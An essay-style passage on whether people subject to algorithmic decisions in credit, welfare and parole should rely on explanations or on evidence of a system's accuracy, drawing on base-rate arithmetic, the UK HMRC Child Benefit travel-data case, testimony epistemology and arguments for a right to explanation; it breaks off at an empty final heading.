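# Rights to explanation and proven reliability as grounds for trusting algorithmic decisions

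## Two grounds for accepting a decision you cannot check

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that an official or firm makes while relying heavily on the software's output. Lenders use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, benefits offices to pick claims for investigation, and parole boards to estimate who will commit another crime. The affected person usually cannot check the result, but she might still have grounds to accept it if someone tells her the reasons for it or shows her that the system is right often enough.

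Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe Aisha, a first-time buyer whose bank's automated system refuses her a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. Suppose she asks why she should accept the decision. The bank might name the ratio as the reason, or it might answer that the system is right 95 times in 100. In the example, the ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or out-of-date data. The first answer lets her discover this, since she can work out her own ratio. The second may be true, but it doesn't help her find the error.

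This case does not establish that reasons are the better ground, because a different explanation could have hidden the mistake. The bank could have told Aisha that a larger deposit would have got her approved, which might also be true. Huang and Grote think that for this sort of error the bank should show applicants the record it holds and ask whether it is correct. And if the ratio had been right, Aisha would have needed evidence about other borrowers, not just the name of the ratio, to learn whether people with such ratios fail to repay.

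### Reasons and records

An explanation is an account of how or why a system reached its output. It is faithful if it names what really produced that output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a clinician who reads an explanation to see whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation would lead the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds. Giving reasons already has a legal basis, for instance in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in the adverse action notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit.

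A track record measures a system's past decisions against what turned out to be true. Reliability is the system's tendency to give correct outputs in the conditions where people use it. The record is evidence of reliability, but a system with a good record can be unreliable in a new setting. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, therefore treats reliability as a propensity, not just a track record. He defends a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source. On that view, nobody has to see inside the algorithm.

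The appeal of this is clearest when the model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. A court can order the owner to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure doesn't make a complicated one readable. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that a lawyer can cross-examine an official but not a model. It also notes that a model can be tested in a way that human judgement rarely can. If a model gives a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, anyone with access can change one input and see whether the outcome flips.

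In their chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the common reply that human decision-makers are black boxes too, and that nobody demands an account of a loan officer's thinking. Decisions about credit, jobs and benefits have mostly come from bureaucracies, not from individuals acting as they see fit, and bureaucracies often have to give reasons and hear challenges because their staff are fallible and hard to read. Replacing the caseworker with software can remove those protections without anyone deciding to do so. This seems right, though it only shows that institutions owe people some procedure, not that an explanation of the model is the best one.

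How much there is to explain also depends on how the software was made. If programmers translated a written policy into code, the institution can cite the policy, though the programmers may have translated it wrongly. If the software imitates past human judgements, or has learned from data which features are associated with default or fraud, the institution may have no reason to cite beyond the pattern itself.

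### Who needs the grounds, and for what

The institution that delegates the decision sees thousands of cases, so it can judge the system mostly by its average results. If the system makes fewer serious errors than the old procedure, the institution has a decent case for keeping it, even without knowing which decisions are wrong. A court or regulator reviewing the system must also ask whether it uses permitted factors, whether anyone validated it (tested it on cases with known outcomes), and whether an audit by someone outside the operating team supports the institution's claims.

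Huang and Grote propose a division of labour in which experts produce the evidence of reliability and the public receives assurance that the evidence exists and meets proper standards. This works for the system as a whole, but less well for an affected person who has only her own case and wants to contest the decision, i.e. demand that the institution revoke it because it was wrong or unlawful. She then has to find the error herself, and the institution may prefer that she not find it. She also tends to get the least detailed information. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes how an explanation built around the clinician's needs can leave out the patient, whom the decision affects most.

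Whether she is "protected" depends on what the word means, and it can mean at least five things:

- Fewer wrong decisions overall. Evidence of accuracy bears on this directly. Reasons may help indirectly: *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that having to disclose how a system works gives organisations an incentive to understand and validate it.
- Finding an error in her own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates the complaint that a system is inaccurate in general from the complaint that a generally accurate system is wrong about one person. Aisha's complaint is of the latter kind, and she can prove it because her ratio is a present fact. Predictions are harder. If 7 in 10 people with a given score reoffend, one person who doesn't reoffend hasn't shown that the score was wrong.
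- Getting the error corrected. For this she needs someone with the power to reopen the case, and neither an explanation nor an error rate supplies that person.
- Knowing how to do better next time, or recourse. "One more internship would have got you an interview" is useful in this sense. "Being three years younger would have" is useless for recourse, but it might be just what she needs to contest the decision as age discrimination.
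- Equal treatment. An explanation can reveal that a forbidden factor tipped one decision, but a pattern across groups shows up only in statistics.

### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a benefits office runs a fraud-detection system on 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
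| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The system classifies 160 + 9,310 = 9,470 people correctly, so it is 94.7% accurate. The base rate, the share of the population with the feature being predicted, is 2%. The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the system wrongly flags, which is 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged correctly. It is 160 out of 650, or about 25%, so about three in four flagged people have done nothing wrong.

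(Usage varies, and it matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides by the number of people flagged when it defines the false positive rate, which would give 75% for the same system.)

Accuracy hides this because honest people dominate the total. A system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate and would catch no fraud at all. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point with a model that is 99% accurate and detects none of the true cases, and gives the general formula. Write p for the base rate, TPR for the share of true cases caught (here 80%) and FPR for the false positive rate:

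precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

With the numbers above, precision is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 24.6%. If the base rate rises to 20% and the system stays the same, precision rises to 80%, while accuracy falls to 92%. So an institution can't assume that a precision figure from one population holds in another, even if the system behaves identically in both. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) does this calculation for COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending. COMPAS's precision for violent reoffending is 47% where the base rate is 17.3%, and is projected to fall to 8% at a base rate of 2%.

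A base rate near 2% is realistic for benefits. A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) puts benefit fraud at 2.2%. The tax authority estimates fraud and error in Child Benefit at 2.0%, although that figure is a share of spending, not of claimants.

Huang and Grote write that if a model is 95% accurate, a person contesting its output needs to argue that she likely belongs to the 5% it gets wrong. This is the wrong test for a flagged claimant in the example. Most flagged claimants are honest, so an error in her case would not be a rare exception. She should ask for the model's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct.

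Whether 25% is bad depends on what the office does with the flag. The figure is rather good for choosing whom to look at, since flagged people are about twelve times as likely to be fraudulent as claimants in general, but it is terrible as a reason to stop someone's payments.

The same system could report risks instead of flags. Scores are calibrated if, for example, people given a 30% risk turn out positive about 30% of the time. If the office gave each of the 650 flagged people a score of 25% and everyone else 0.4%, the scores would be calibrated, and staff could at least see how weak the suspicion was. But calibration is not enough by itself. If all 10,000 people got a score of 2%, the scores would also be calibrated, but they would be useless for distinguishing higher-risk people from the rest.

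It doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a score that is calibrated for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common threshold, precision is similar (73.1% and 68.5%), but the false positive rate is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, but then people with the same score can be treated differently depending on their group. Equal treatment could reasonably mean that a score means the same for everyone or that innocent people run the same risk whichever group they belong to, and in this example the two conflict.

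### When a record stops applying

All of this assumes that the measured numbers still hold when the system goes into use. In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, piloted matching Child Benefit claims against airline travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It expanded this in August 2025, opening 23,794 enquiries by October and suspending payments at the start of each. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's spending watchdog, reports that 61% of the people whose payments were suspended in the pilot proved ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout.

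Part of the gap comes from a payroll check. In the pilot, experienced staff removed claimants with evidence of a continuing UK job before anyone lost a payment. In the rollout, HMRC moved the check to the end because its temporary staff could not do it. The period of travel examined also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. But the pilot's figure was 54% even after adding back the people the payroll check had removed. HMRC attributes the remaining difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which probably loosened the test. So it isn't clear how much the match itself got worse.

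Precision was plainly bad for some people. Claimants who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border could look as if they had never returned. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported to Parliament that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants were eligible, so precision for that group was about 10%.

A track record is only as good as the method for deciding what "turned out to be true", and this one also depended on when cases were counted. In Marks's figures, the share of closed cases confirmed as ineligible was 19% in October 2025, 8% in December, 41% in February and 39% by July, because eligible claimants' cases tended to close first. HMRC also terminated payments when people did not reply, so the "ineligible" total probably includes some who were entitled but never answered the letter.

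HMRC said that it used no automated decision-making and that staff made the decisions. The exercise still fits the definition of an algorithmic decision, because the data match determined whom staff looked at. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the UK benefits department is testing a similar arrangement, in which a model chooses claims for review and staff make all the decisions.

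### Four questions for each case

HMRC wrote to claimants to say that it had suspended their payments and to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. Many also received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions.

What did anyone know about accuracy? HMRC had the pilot results, which were good and described a different procedure.

This case narrowly favours reasons over evidence of accuracy as a way of exposing faults. HMRC learned of the problem in mid-October 2025 from claimants' calls and from members of Parliament, while its general count of complaints showed no increase. Claimants could recognise the fault because they knew where they lived and the letters had told them that this was in dispute.

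HMRC automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, and by April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Since March 2026 it has given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

The credit, employment, welfare and criminal justice cases that follow are useful together because they combine reasons and evidence of accuracy in different ways. If people always got both or neither, nobody could tell which had helped them.

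## Trusting a source because of its record

When a bank tells Aisha that its system is right 95 times in 100, it gives her the same kind of reason people have for believing a witness who has usually been right before. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning from what others say, which includes evidence in court, textbooks, diagnoses and a stranger's directions. The argument for accepting an algorithmic decision because of the system's record borrows from work on when a hearer may believe a speaker, and it has some of the same problems.

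### Evidence first or trust first

David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) is the classic statement of the demand for evidence. Hume held that we believe reports only because we have observed that they usually match the facts, much as we expect better weather in June than in December. He weighs the observations on each side. A hundred against fifty leave a matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. He says a hearer should trust witnesses less when they are few, contradict each other, have an interest in what they say or report something unusual. The last of these anticipates the arithmetic of base rates. Because fraud is rare, a fraud flag needs a better source than a report of something common.

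Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and induction. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, started from trust instead. In 1764 he set out two principles, which *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes. The first is that people naturally tend to speak the truth, and the second is that they have a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Reid thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. Diller restates the disposition to believe as a rule that a hearer can override, "Accept others' assertions." On this anti-reductionist view, a hearer needs no evidence to begin with, only an absence of reasons for doubt.

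C. A. J. Coady revived the dispute in his 1992 book *Testimony*. He argued against Hume that people have personally checked only a small fraction of the reports they rely on, and that appealing to what people in general have observed means using testimony to justify testimony. Elizabeth Fricker replied for the reductionists, in papers of the 1990s, that a hearer doesn't have to justify testimony as a whole, only monitor the particular speaker on the particular occasion for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that we are entitled to accept whatever someone intelligibly presents as true unless we have stronger reasons not to. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Learning from Words* (2008) that the hearer needs some positive reason to accept a statement and that the statement itself has to be reliable. Her best-known example is a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches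 it accurately. The pupils learn the facts although the teacher doesn't believe them, so the reliability of the statement matters more than the speaker's state of mind.

The dispute is easier to settle for software than for people. Reid trusts testimony by default because people naturally tell the truth and need a motive to lie, and Burge does so because an intelligible statement probably comes from a rational source. Neither reason applies to a credit score. Someone who accepts Reid's view of people can therefore still follow Hume in requiring evidence of reliability before trusting a score. Lackey's example of the teacher suggests that lacking beliefs doesn't disqualify a source whose outputs are reliable.

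### How a novice chooses an expert

Alvin Goldman gave "reliable" its technical role in a 1979 essay, *What Is Justified Belief?* On his version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. Eyesight in good light is reliable, unlike wishful thinking. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable, so a loan officer could justifiably rely on an untested scoring system to conclude that an applicant will default, provided the system was in fact reliable.

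That isn't much use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the system. Goldman took up the practical question in 2001, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, where a novice faces two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including credentials
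- signs of interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Some of this applies poorly to machines. Goldman warned that disciples who only repeat a guru add nothing to the guru's word. Two scoring models trained on the same credit files may likewise agree because they share a mistake. Loan applicants also don't choose the bank's model, whereas Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* treats AI systems as "pseudoexperts" that people must choose among, as they do among human experts.

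Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, since she can often check them without any expertise. Even if she can't follow an astronomer's calculations, she can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Track records are harder to check for decisions about people. A lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. Similarly, a parole board can't learn whether the prisoners it kept in prison would have reoffended if released. The record therefore contains the least evidence about the people with most reason to complain, and high accuracy on the accepted cases doesn't make up for that.

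### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended Goldman's idea to scientific computer simulations in 2018, under the name computational reliabilism. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applied it to medicine, using the example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if they can't follow the calculation.

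The formal claim compares two probabilities. The next results are more likely to be trustworthy if a reliable process produced the earlier ones than if an unreliable process produced them by luck. Taken alone this is weak. A system that was right 60% of the time would pass if the lucky guesser was right half the time. Most of the work therefore falls to the reliability indicators, i.e. the evidence that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek had four:

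- Verification and validation. Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with data from the world.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact, for instance of a poor idealisation.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. This concerns methods of design and coding as well as finished systems.
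- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the field.

A track record of past decisions is thus only part of the evidence. Durán later sorted the indicators into three types: technical performance, how a system uses a field's concepts and theories, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. Each is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Failures also count as evidence. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients overdoses, had been inadequately tested, displayed cryptic error messages and had no backup safety mechanism, all of which were signs of unreliability.

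A notorious face classifier shows the limits of accuracy. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people convicted of crimes or wanted by the police. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.954, which is the chance that it ranks a random "criminal" above a random "non-criminal". Durán reads this as about 95% correct, which is a different measure. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had found a real pattern. Durán still calls it unreliable, because it contained no concept of criminality and no connection to any theory of why people commit crimes.

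A simpler diagnosis is that the test showed the network could sort these photographs into these two collections, which is a different task from recognising criminals. But if Durán's diagnosis is right, computational reliabilism requires more than a good record. It also requires reasons why this kind of system should work, though not reasons for each output.

Durán and Jongsma offer a regress argument that transparency is not needed. Suppose a black box A classifies skin lesions, and a second program P displays how the size, shape and colour of a mole led A to "melanoma". The doctor now needs grounds for believing P, which might ignore relevant variables or group cases misleadingly. She can't see inside P either, so she has the same problem with P that she had with A. Durán and Jongsma conclude that grounds for trust should come from outside the algorithm.

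This is a good argument against taking post-hoc explanations on faith. It doesn't apply to a points table that is itself the model, because there is nothing left to interpret. It also doesn't rule out testing P, much as a reliabilist would test A. Durán and Jongsma seem to partly accept this. In their abstract, they describe computational reliabilism as not requiring transparency, but they later call transparency necessary though insufficient and propose adding it to the indicators. It is more defensible to treat seeing how an algorithm works as useful, but not always necessary, evidence of its reliability.

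Medicine supplies the best precedent for doing without. Alex London argued in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still can't fully explain lithium. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led medicine astray. London concluded that careful validation of a system for a specific use should count for more than an explanation of its workings. (Whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people is a separate argument, which belongs with the case for reasons.)

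It is hard to dispute that a good trial is a better reason to trust a drug than a plausible explanation of how it works. The comparison with credit or welfare decisions is looser. A drug trial observes patients with and without the treatment, whereas nobody sees whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Patients can also decline the drug, and they mostly want the same thing as their doctors. A benefits office that wants to save money may have different aims from a claimant who needs the payment.

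Even in medicine, Durán and Jongsma concede that justified trust in a result does not by itself justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both could say they were putting safety first. The probability is the same for both, and the choice depends on how they weigh unnecessary treatment against a missed infection. Similarly, however accurate a fraud score is, an official must still choose whether to ask a question, open an investigation or stop a payment.

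### Witness or instrument

A driver who learns of a traffic jam from Google Maps might once have heard about it from a radio reporter. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, nevertheless classes her belief as instrumental, closer to reading a gauge than to believing a person. The belief can be justified, since the app can be reliable, but it leaves a gap in responsibility that ordinary testimony does not.

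Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, bases a stronger objection on that gap. Trust differs from mere reliance because people we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, so they trust colleagues who can answer for it. Likewise, a user who doesn't understand an instrument trusts the engineers who do. Some machine-learning systems have no such engineer. Koskinen describes a printed patch of psychedelic colours that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, for reasons that are still not entirely clear. She thinks computational reliabilism describes scientific practice well but leaves out responsibility.

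In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures. Ortmann argues that we can trust it because researchers have established its reliability through empirical tests and the people who ran those tests are trustworthy, even if nobody can answer for everything the network learned in training.

Ortmann is probably right about what it takes to believe a prediction. But AlphaFold2 is a favourable example, because a laboratory can determine a protein's structure independently of the system's prediction. Someone whom a bank has wrongly refused wants somebody to answer for the error, not just a well-founded belief. The bank can take responsibility even if none of its staff can trace how the model reached the refusal, but the model's record can't replace a responsible person.

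### Reliable for whom, and at what?

Reliability is a property of a type of process, and every decision falls under many types. Epistemologists call this the generality problem for Goldman's theory, and it is closely related to the reference class problem in statistics. Aisha is a mortgage applicant, a first-time buyer and perhaps also self-employed or new to the country. The system may have a different error rate for each description, and a track record alone doesn't determine which rate applies to her. In HMRC's Child Benefit exercise, a claimant in Belfast belonged both to the rollout as a whole and to the Northern Ireland group, for which the match was much less precise.

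A sensible reply is to use the narrowest class that affects the error rate. The Belfast claimant should care about the Northern Ireland figure, because the land border affected the match. But nobody will count those cases separately until someone suspects that the border matters. Narrower classes also contain fewer cases.

Suppose a validator checks 300 independent decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% when p = 1%. By the usual 95% standard, the record therefore rules out only error rates above about 1%. A system with a 1% error rate would make about 1,000 errors in decisions about 100,000 people. When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

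Small subgroups are much worse:

| Errors found | Observed error rate | Rates compatible with the result (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 7.5% to 13.0% |
| 500 of 5,000 | 10% | 9.2% to 10.9% |

With 50 cases, the institution can't tell whether the system is wrong about one in thirty members of the group or one in five. Whether error rates differ between groups matters a good deal for the COMPAS score, but failing to find a difference may only mean that there was too little data.

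These ranges are also optimistic because they assume errors are independent. If a database has lost the return flights of everyone who used a particular airport, checking 300 passengers from that airport is closer to one test than to 300.

### When the population changes

Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and he thought the prince reasoned soundly. The prince had never known a cold climate, so frost did not contradict his experience. A system's record can likewise mislead an institution about conditions the record does not cover.

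A system's overall accuracy can change just because the mix of people changes. Suppose a lender's software is right about 98% of employees and 80% of the self-employed. In a town where nine in ten applicants are employees, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%. In a town with equal numbers of each, it is 89%. The software is equally accurate for each group in both towns, but a lender that quotes the first town's figure in the second overstates its accuracy there.

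In other cases the old relationship between features and outcomes stops holding. Durán's examples include face recognition after people began wearing masks, and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Despite Watson's reported success in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched the local doctors' best judgement. Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure, though, and the American success seems to have been exaggerated. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a starker case, the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the old code allotted, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. The module's success on Ariane 4 was little evidence that it would work on a faster flight.

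Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, turns this into a general argument against what he calls brute induction, which is relying on a model only because it has been accurate so far. Developers usually test a model on cases held back from its training data. Good results show that it works on cases from the same source. But many models that do equally well on such a test can behave very differently in use, and kinds of case that are rare in the sample may be more common in the world. People cannot read the model's general rules, so they cannot say in advance where it will fail.

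Duede argues that telescopes aren't a counterexample, even though people used them before they understood optics. In his view, a telescope exploits a stable physical process, so careful trials can establish its limits, whereas a deep learning model has no comparable process connecting its output to the world. He concludes only that past accuracy can't be the whole justification for using such models, not that they are unreliable or that nobody can be justified in using them.

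That seems right about test results, but less clearly right about records from actual use. An institution that follows up a random sample of its decisions every month is still relying on induction, but it will notice many of the failures that Duede describes, though only after some people have lost money. Durán proposes that users treat reliability as conditional and suspend their trust when the conditions behind the original evidence no longer hold, until somebody restores those conditions or modifies the system. This protects people only if the institution monitors the conditions, which HMRC did not do when the period covered by its travel data grew.

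### Rare and terrible errors

An average success rate can hide how severe errors are, as well as where they occur. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single egregious mistake can be enough to withdraw the label "reliable", even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán takes this seriously and gives the example of a forensic face recognition system with a flawless record that then places an innocent person at a crime scene. A reliabilist who only counts successes would still have to call the system reliable.

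Durán first distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Users can test for this by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the terrible error doesn't recur, they may put it down to bad luck and go on trusting the system. If it does, the fault is probably systematic, and they should look for the indicator of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. They may then have to suspend trust or replace the indicator with a better one.

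Very few errors in credit or welfare decisions would be excusable under the rerun test, because most scoring software gives the same score each time it processes the same file. A wrong decision about Aisha would therefore recur on every run and count as systematic, even if files like hers were rare.

NarxCare, a US system that flags possible misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. Nobody had thought to test for this. When an indicator is missing, as here, Durán recommends wider debate about the system and, in critical cases like Kathryn's, a check of the patient's own history. He calls this a partial return to a human-centred epistemology. It is also close to what Aisha needed, which was to see the facts on file and correct them. Defending the system's general reliability against its worst errors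 therefore seems to require something very like reasons in the individual case.

Durán has a stronger case for rejecting perfection as the standard. Every method of deciding about people, including one based on explanations, will sometimes make a dreadful mistake, and Humphreys gives no rule for which mistakes are bad enough to disqualify a method.

### A good statistic and one person

Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while one stands aside, and camera footage shows how many took part but not their faces. The prosecutor charges one of the prisoners at random. That prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people think a court should convict him. It might well convict him on the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time. The legal scholar Charles Nesson gave a version of this example in 1979, and the puzzle is known as the proof paradox.

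Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in 1986 that evidence against a person should have a causal connection to what that person did. The eyewitness saw the defendant, whereas the 99% statistic would be the same for any defendant. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test in 2012. If the defendant had been innocent, the eyewitness would probably not have identified him, but the statistic would have been equally strong evidence against him.

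Both tests separate things that institutions tend to group together as "data". An employer's record of wages that a claimant never declared is evidence about her, and it would probably not exist if she had not worked. A fraud score based on her age, address and household would be the same whether or not she had worked. Predictions do even worse, because a default three years from now can't have caused anything in today's file. Any connection must come from a common cause, such as falling income.

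A reliabilist can reply that the eyewitness's 95% is a statistic too, and that we routinely accept group evidence. Insurers, for example, charge young drivers more on the basis of averages, and few people call this unjust. The reply works fairly well for pricing and for choosing whom to check, but badly for a finding of fraud, which blames someone for a particular act. Parole is hard to classify because the board isn't declaring the prisoner guilty of a new crime, yet she stays in prison on account of one she has not committed. The reply's strength depends on whether the decision distributes a risk or condemns a person, and greater accuracy doesn't change which of these it does.

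### Who can know the record

Under Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if nobody can show that it is. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think this is unsuitable for people who must act responsibly. They note that computational reliabilism does ask users to give reasons for thinking a process reliable. They make three amendments to the theory, all of which matter outside the laboratory.

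They attribute reliability to the person and the machine together. If a rescue robot's display shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output is then part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the novice. If a benefits office tests its software and later gives the flags to less experienced staff, it has not tested the process it now uses.

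They also require more reliability when the stakes are higher. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays may know it well enough if a late deposit means a small fine, but not if it means disaster. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) similarly argues that opacity undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes settings. Some philosophers disagree, holding that stakes affect what we should do but never what we know. The dispute hardly matters to an affected person, because on either view an error rate that is fine for sorting letters is too high for stopping someone's income.

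Most users and affected people can't evaluate a validation study, even if the institution publishes one, so Schmidt and Blatt's last amendment is to have independent certifiers do it for them. The certifiers would need a "construction model" listing the main design choices, the problems that developers foresaw and what they did about them, which would restore some transparency, at least for experts.

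Certification is a reasonable solution, and it means the affected person is again relying on ordinary human testimony, since she believes the system is reliable because a certifier says so. She can ask Hume's questions about the certifier, most importantly whether it has an interest in the answer, and Goldman's, including how often its past certificates proved correct. If the vendor chose and paid the certifier, the answers may not reassure her. Where no certifier exists and no law requires anyone to validate the system, she has only the word of the institution that refused her.

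## Why people may be owed reasons from an accurate system

Even if a trustworthy certifier existed and confirmed that the bank's system is right as often as the bank says, Aisha might still think the bank owes her reasons for refusing her. Several philosophers agree, and argue that people can be owed reasons even when the system is accurate.

### Speaking up for oneself

Most of the debate responds to Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She follows T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on the discretion of decision-makers. Her argument goes roughly like this:

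1. People have a right to a protection if it guards an important and widespread interest against a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost.
2. In hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, they have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy".
3. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
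5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy includes the abilities to make one's interests count when an institution writes its rules, plan around the rules that exist, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Accuracy provides none of these abilities. If a tax office applied secret rules without ever making an error, people still couldn't plan for their tax bills or object to the rules.

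According to Vredenburgh, a borrower who wants to plan needs to know the lender's rules in outline and what generally causes people to repay. To challenge a decision, she needs to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. Vredenburgh doesn't ask institutions to disclose the inner workings of their models. The Australian welfare system known as Robodebt shows how general information can be enough. It looked for overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was entitled to support. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

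A defender of track records would probably attack Premise 4, because evidence of unfairness might be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, although no employer had explained anything. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't recognise a red score as grounds for complaint. They would need to know why the employer considered the test relevant.

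But the employer's reasons are its own case for the test, and an applicant without expertise might simply find them convincing. The other applicants lack the lawyer at least as much as the explanation. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, since she also wants people to have free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers in welfare offices. Personalised explanations are useful but expensive, and cheap, simple ones may be too crude to use. Her answer is for institutions to state their rules at a high level and for experts to help people apply them.

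For very complex models, even the high-level rules may be somewhat inaccurate. Vredenburgh would then look at the stakes. If a decision imposes serious harm or concerns an entitlement, she would rule out systems that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. She would accept rougher explanations for benefits such as jobs, as long as applicants are equally well placed to use them. She also says that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision if there is no appeals process.

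### Other grounds for the duty

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, summarises Seth Lazar's argument from political power. Automated systems intensify existing power relations, so the people who authorise that power must be able to determine whether its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority. An accurate system could fail this test, because citizens can't learn from an error rate who chose the rules or whether they had any right to. On this account the institution owes its explanation to the public, and publishing how the system works might be enough, even if Aisha never received a letter.

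Huang and Grote cite Grant and colleagues (2025) and Dishaw (2025) as holding that self-advocacy is not a fundamental enough basis for the right to explanation. Dishaw thinks that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision, which a published description of the system would not supply. Drawing on Grant and colleagues, Huang and Grote say that an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair too. If so, evidence of accuracy is part of what a decision-maker owes people, and it can't replace the rest.

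Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, derive the right from informed consent, which they understand as an assurance of trust. This argument fits a company's customers better than benefit claimants, who have little choice about handing over their data. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) draws on the moral arguments to advise institutions against AI systems that leave staff with nothing to do but check outputs. It allows opaque tools in other roles if the staff can still explain the decision.

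### Doubts about the right

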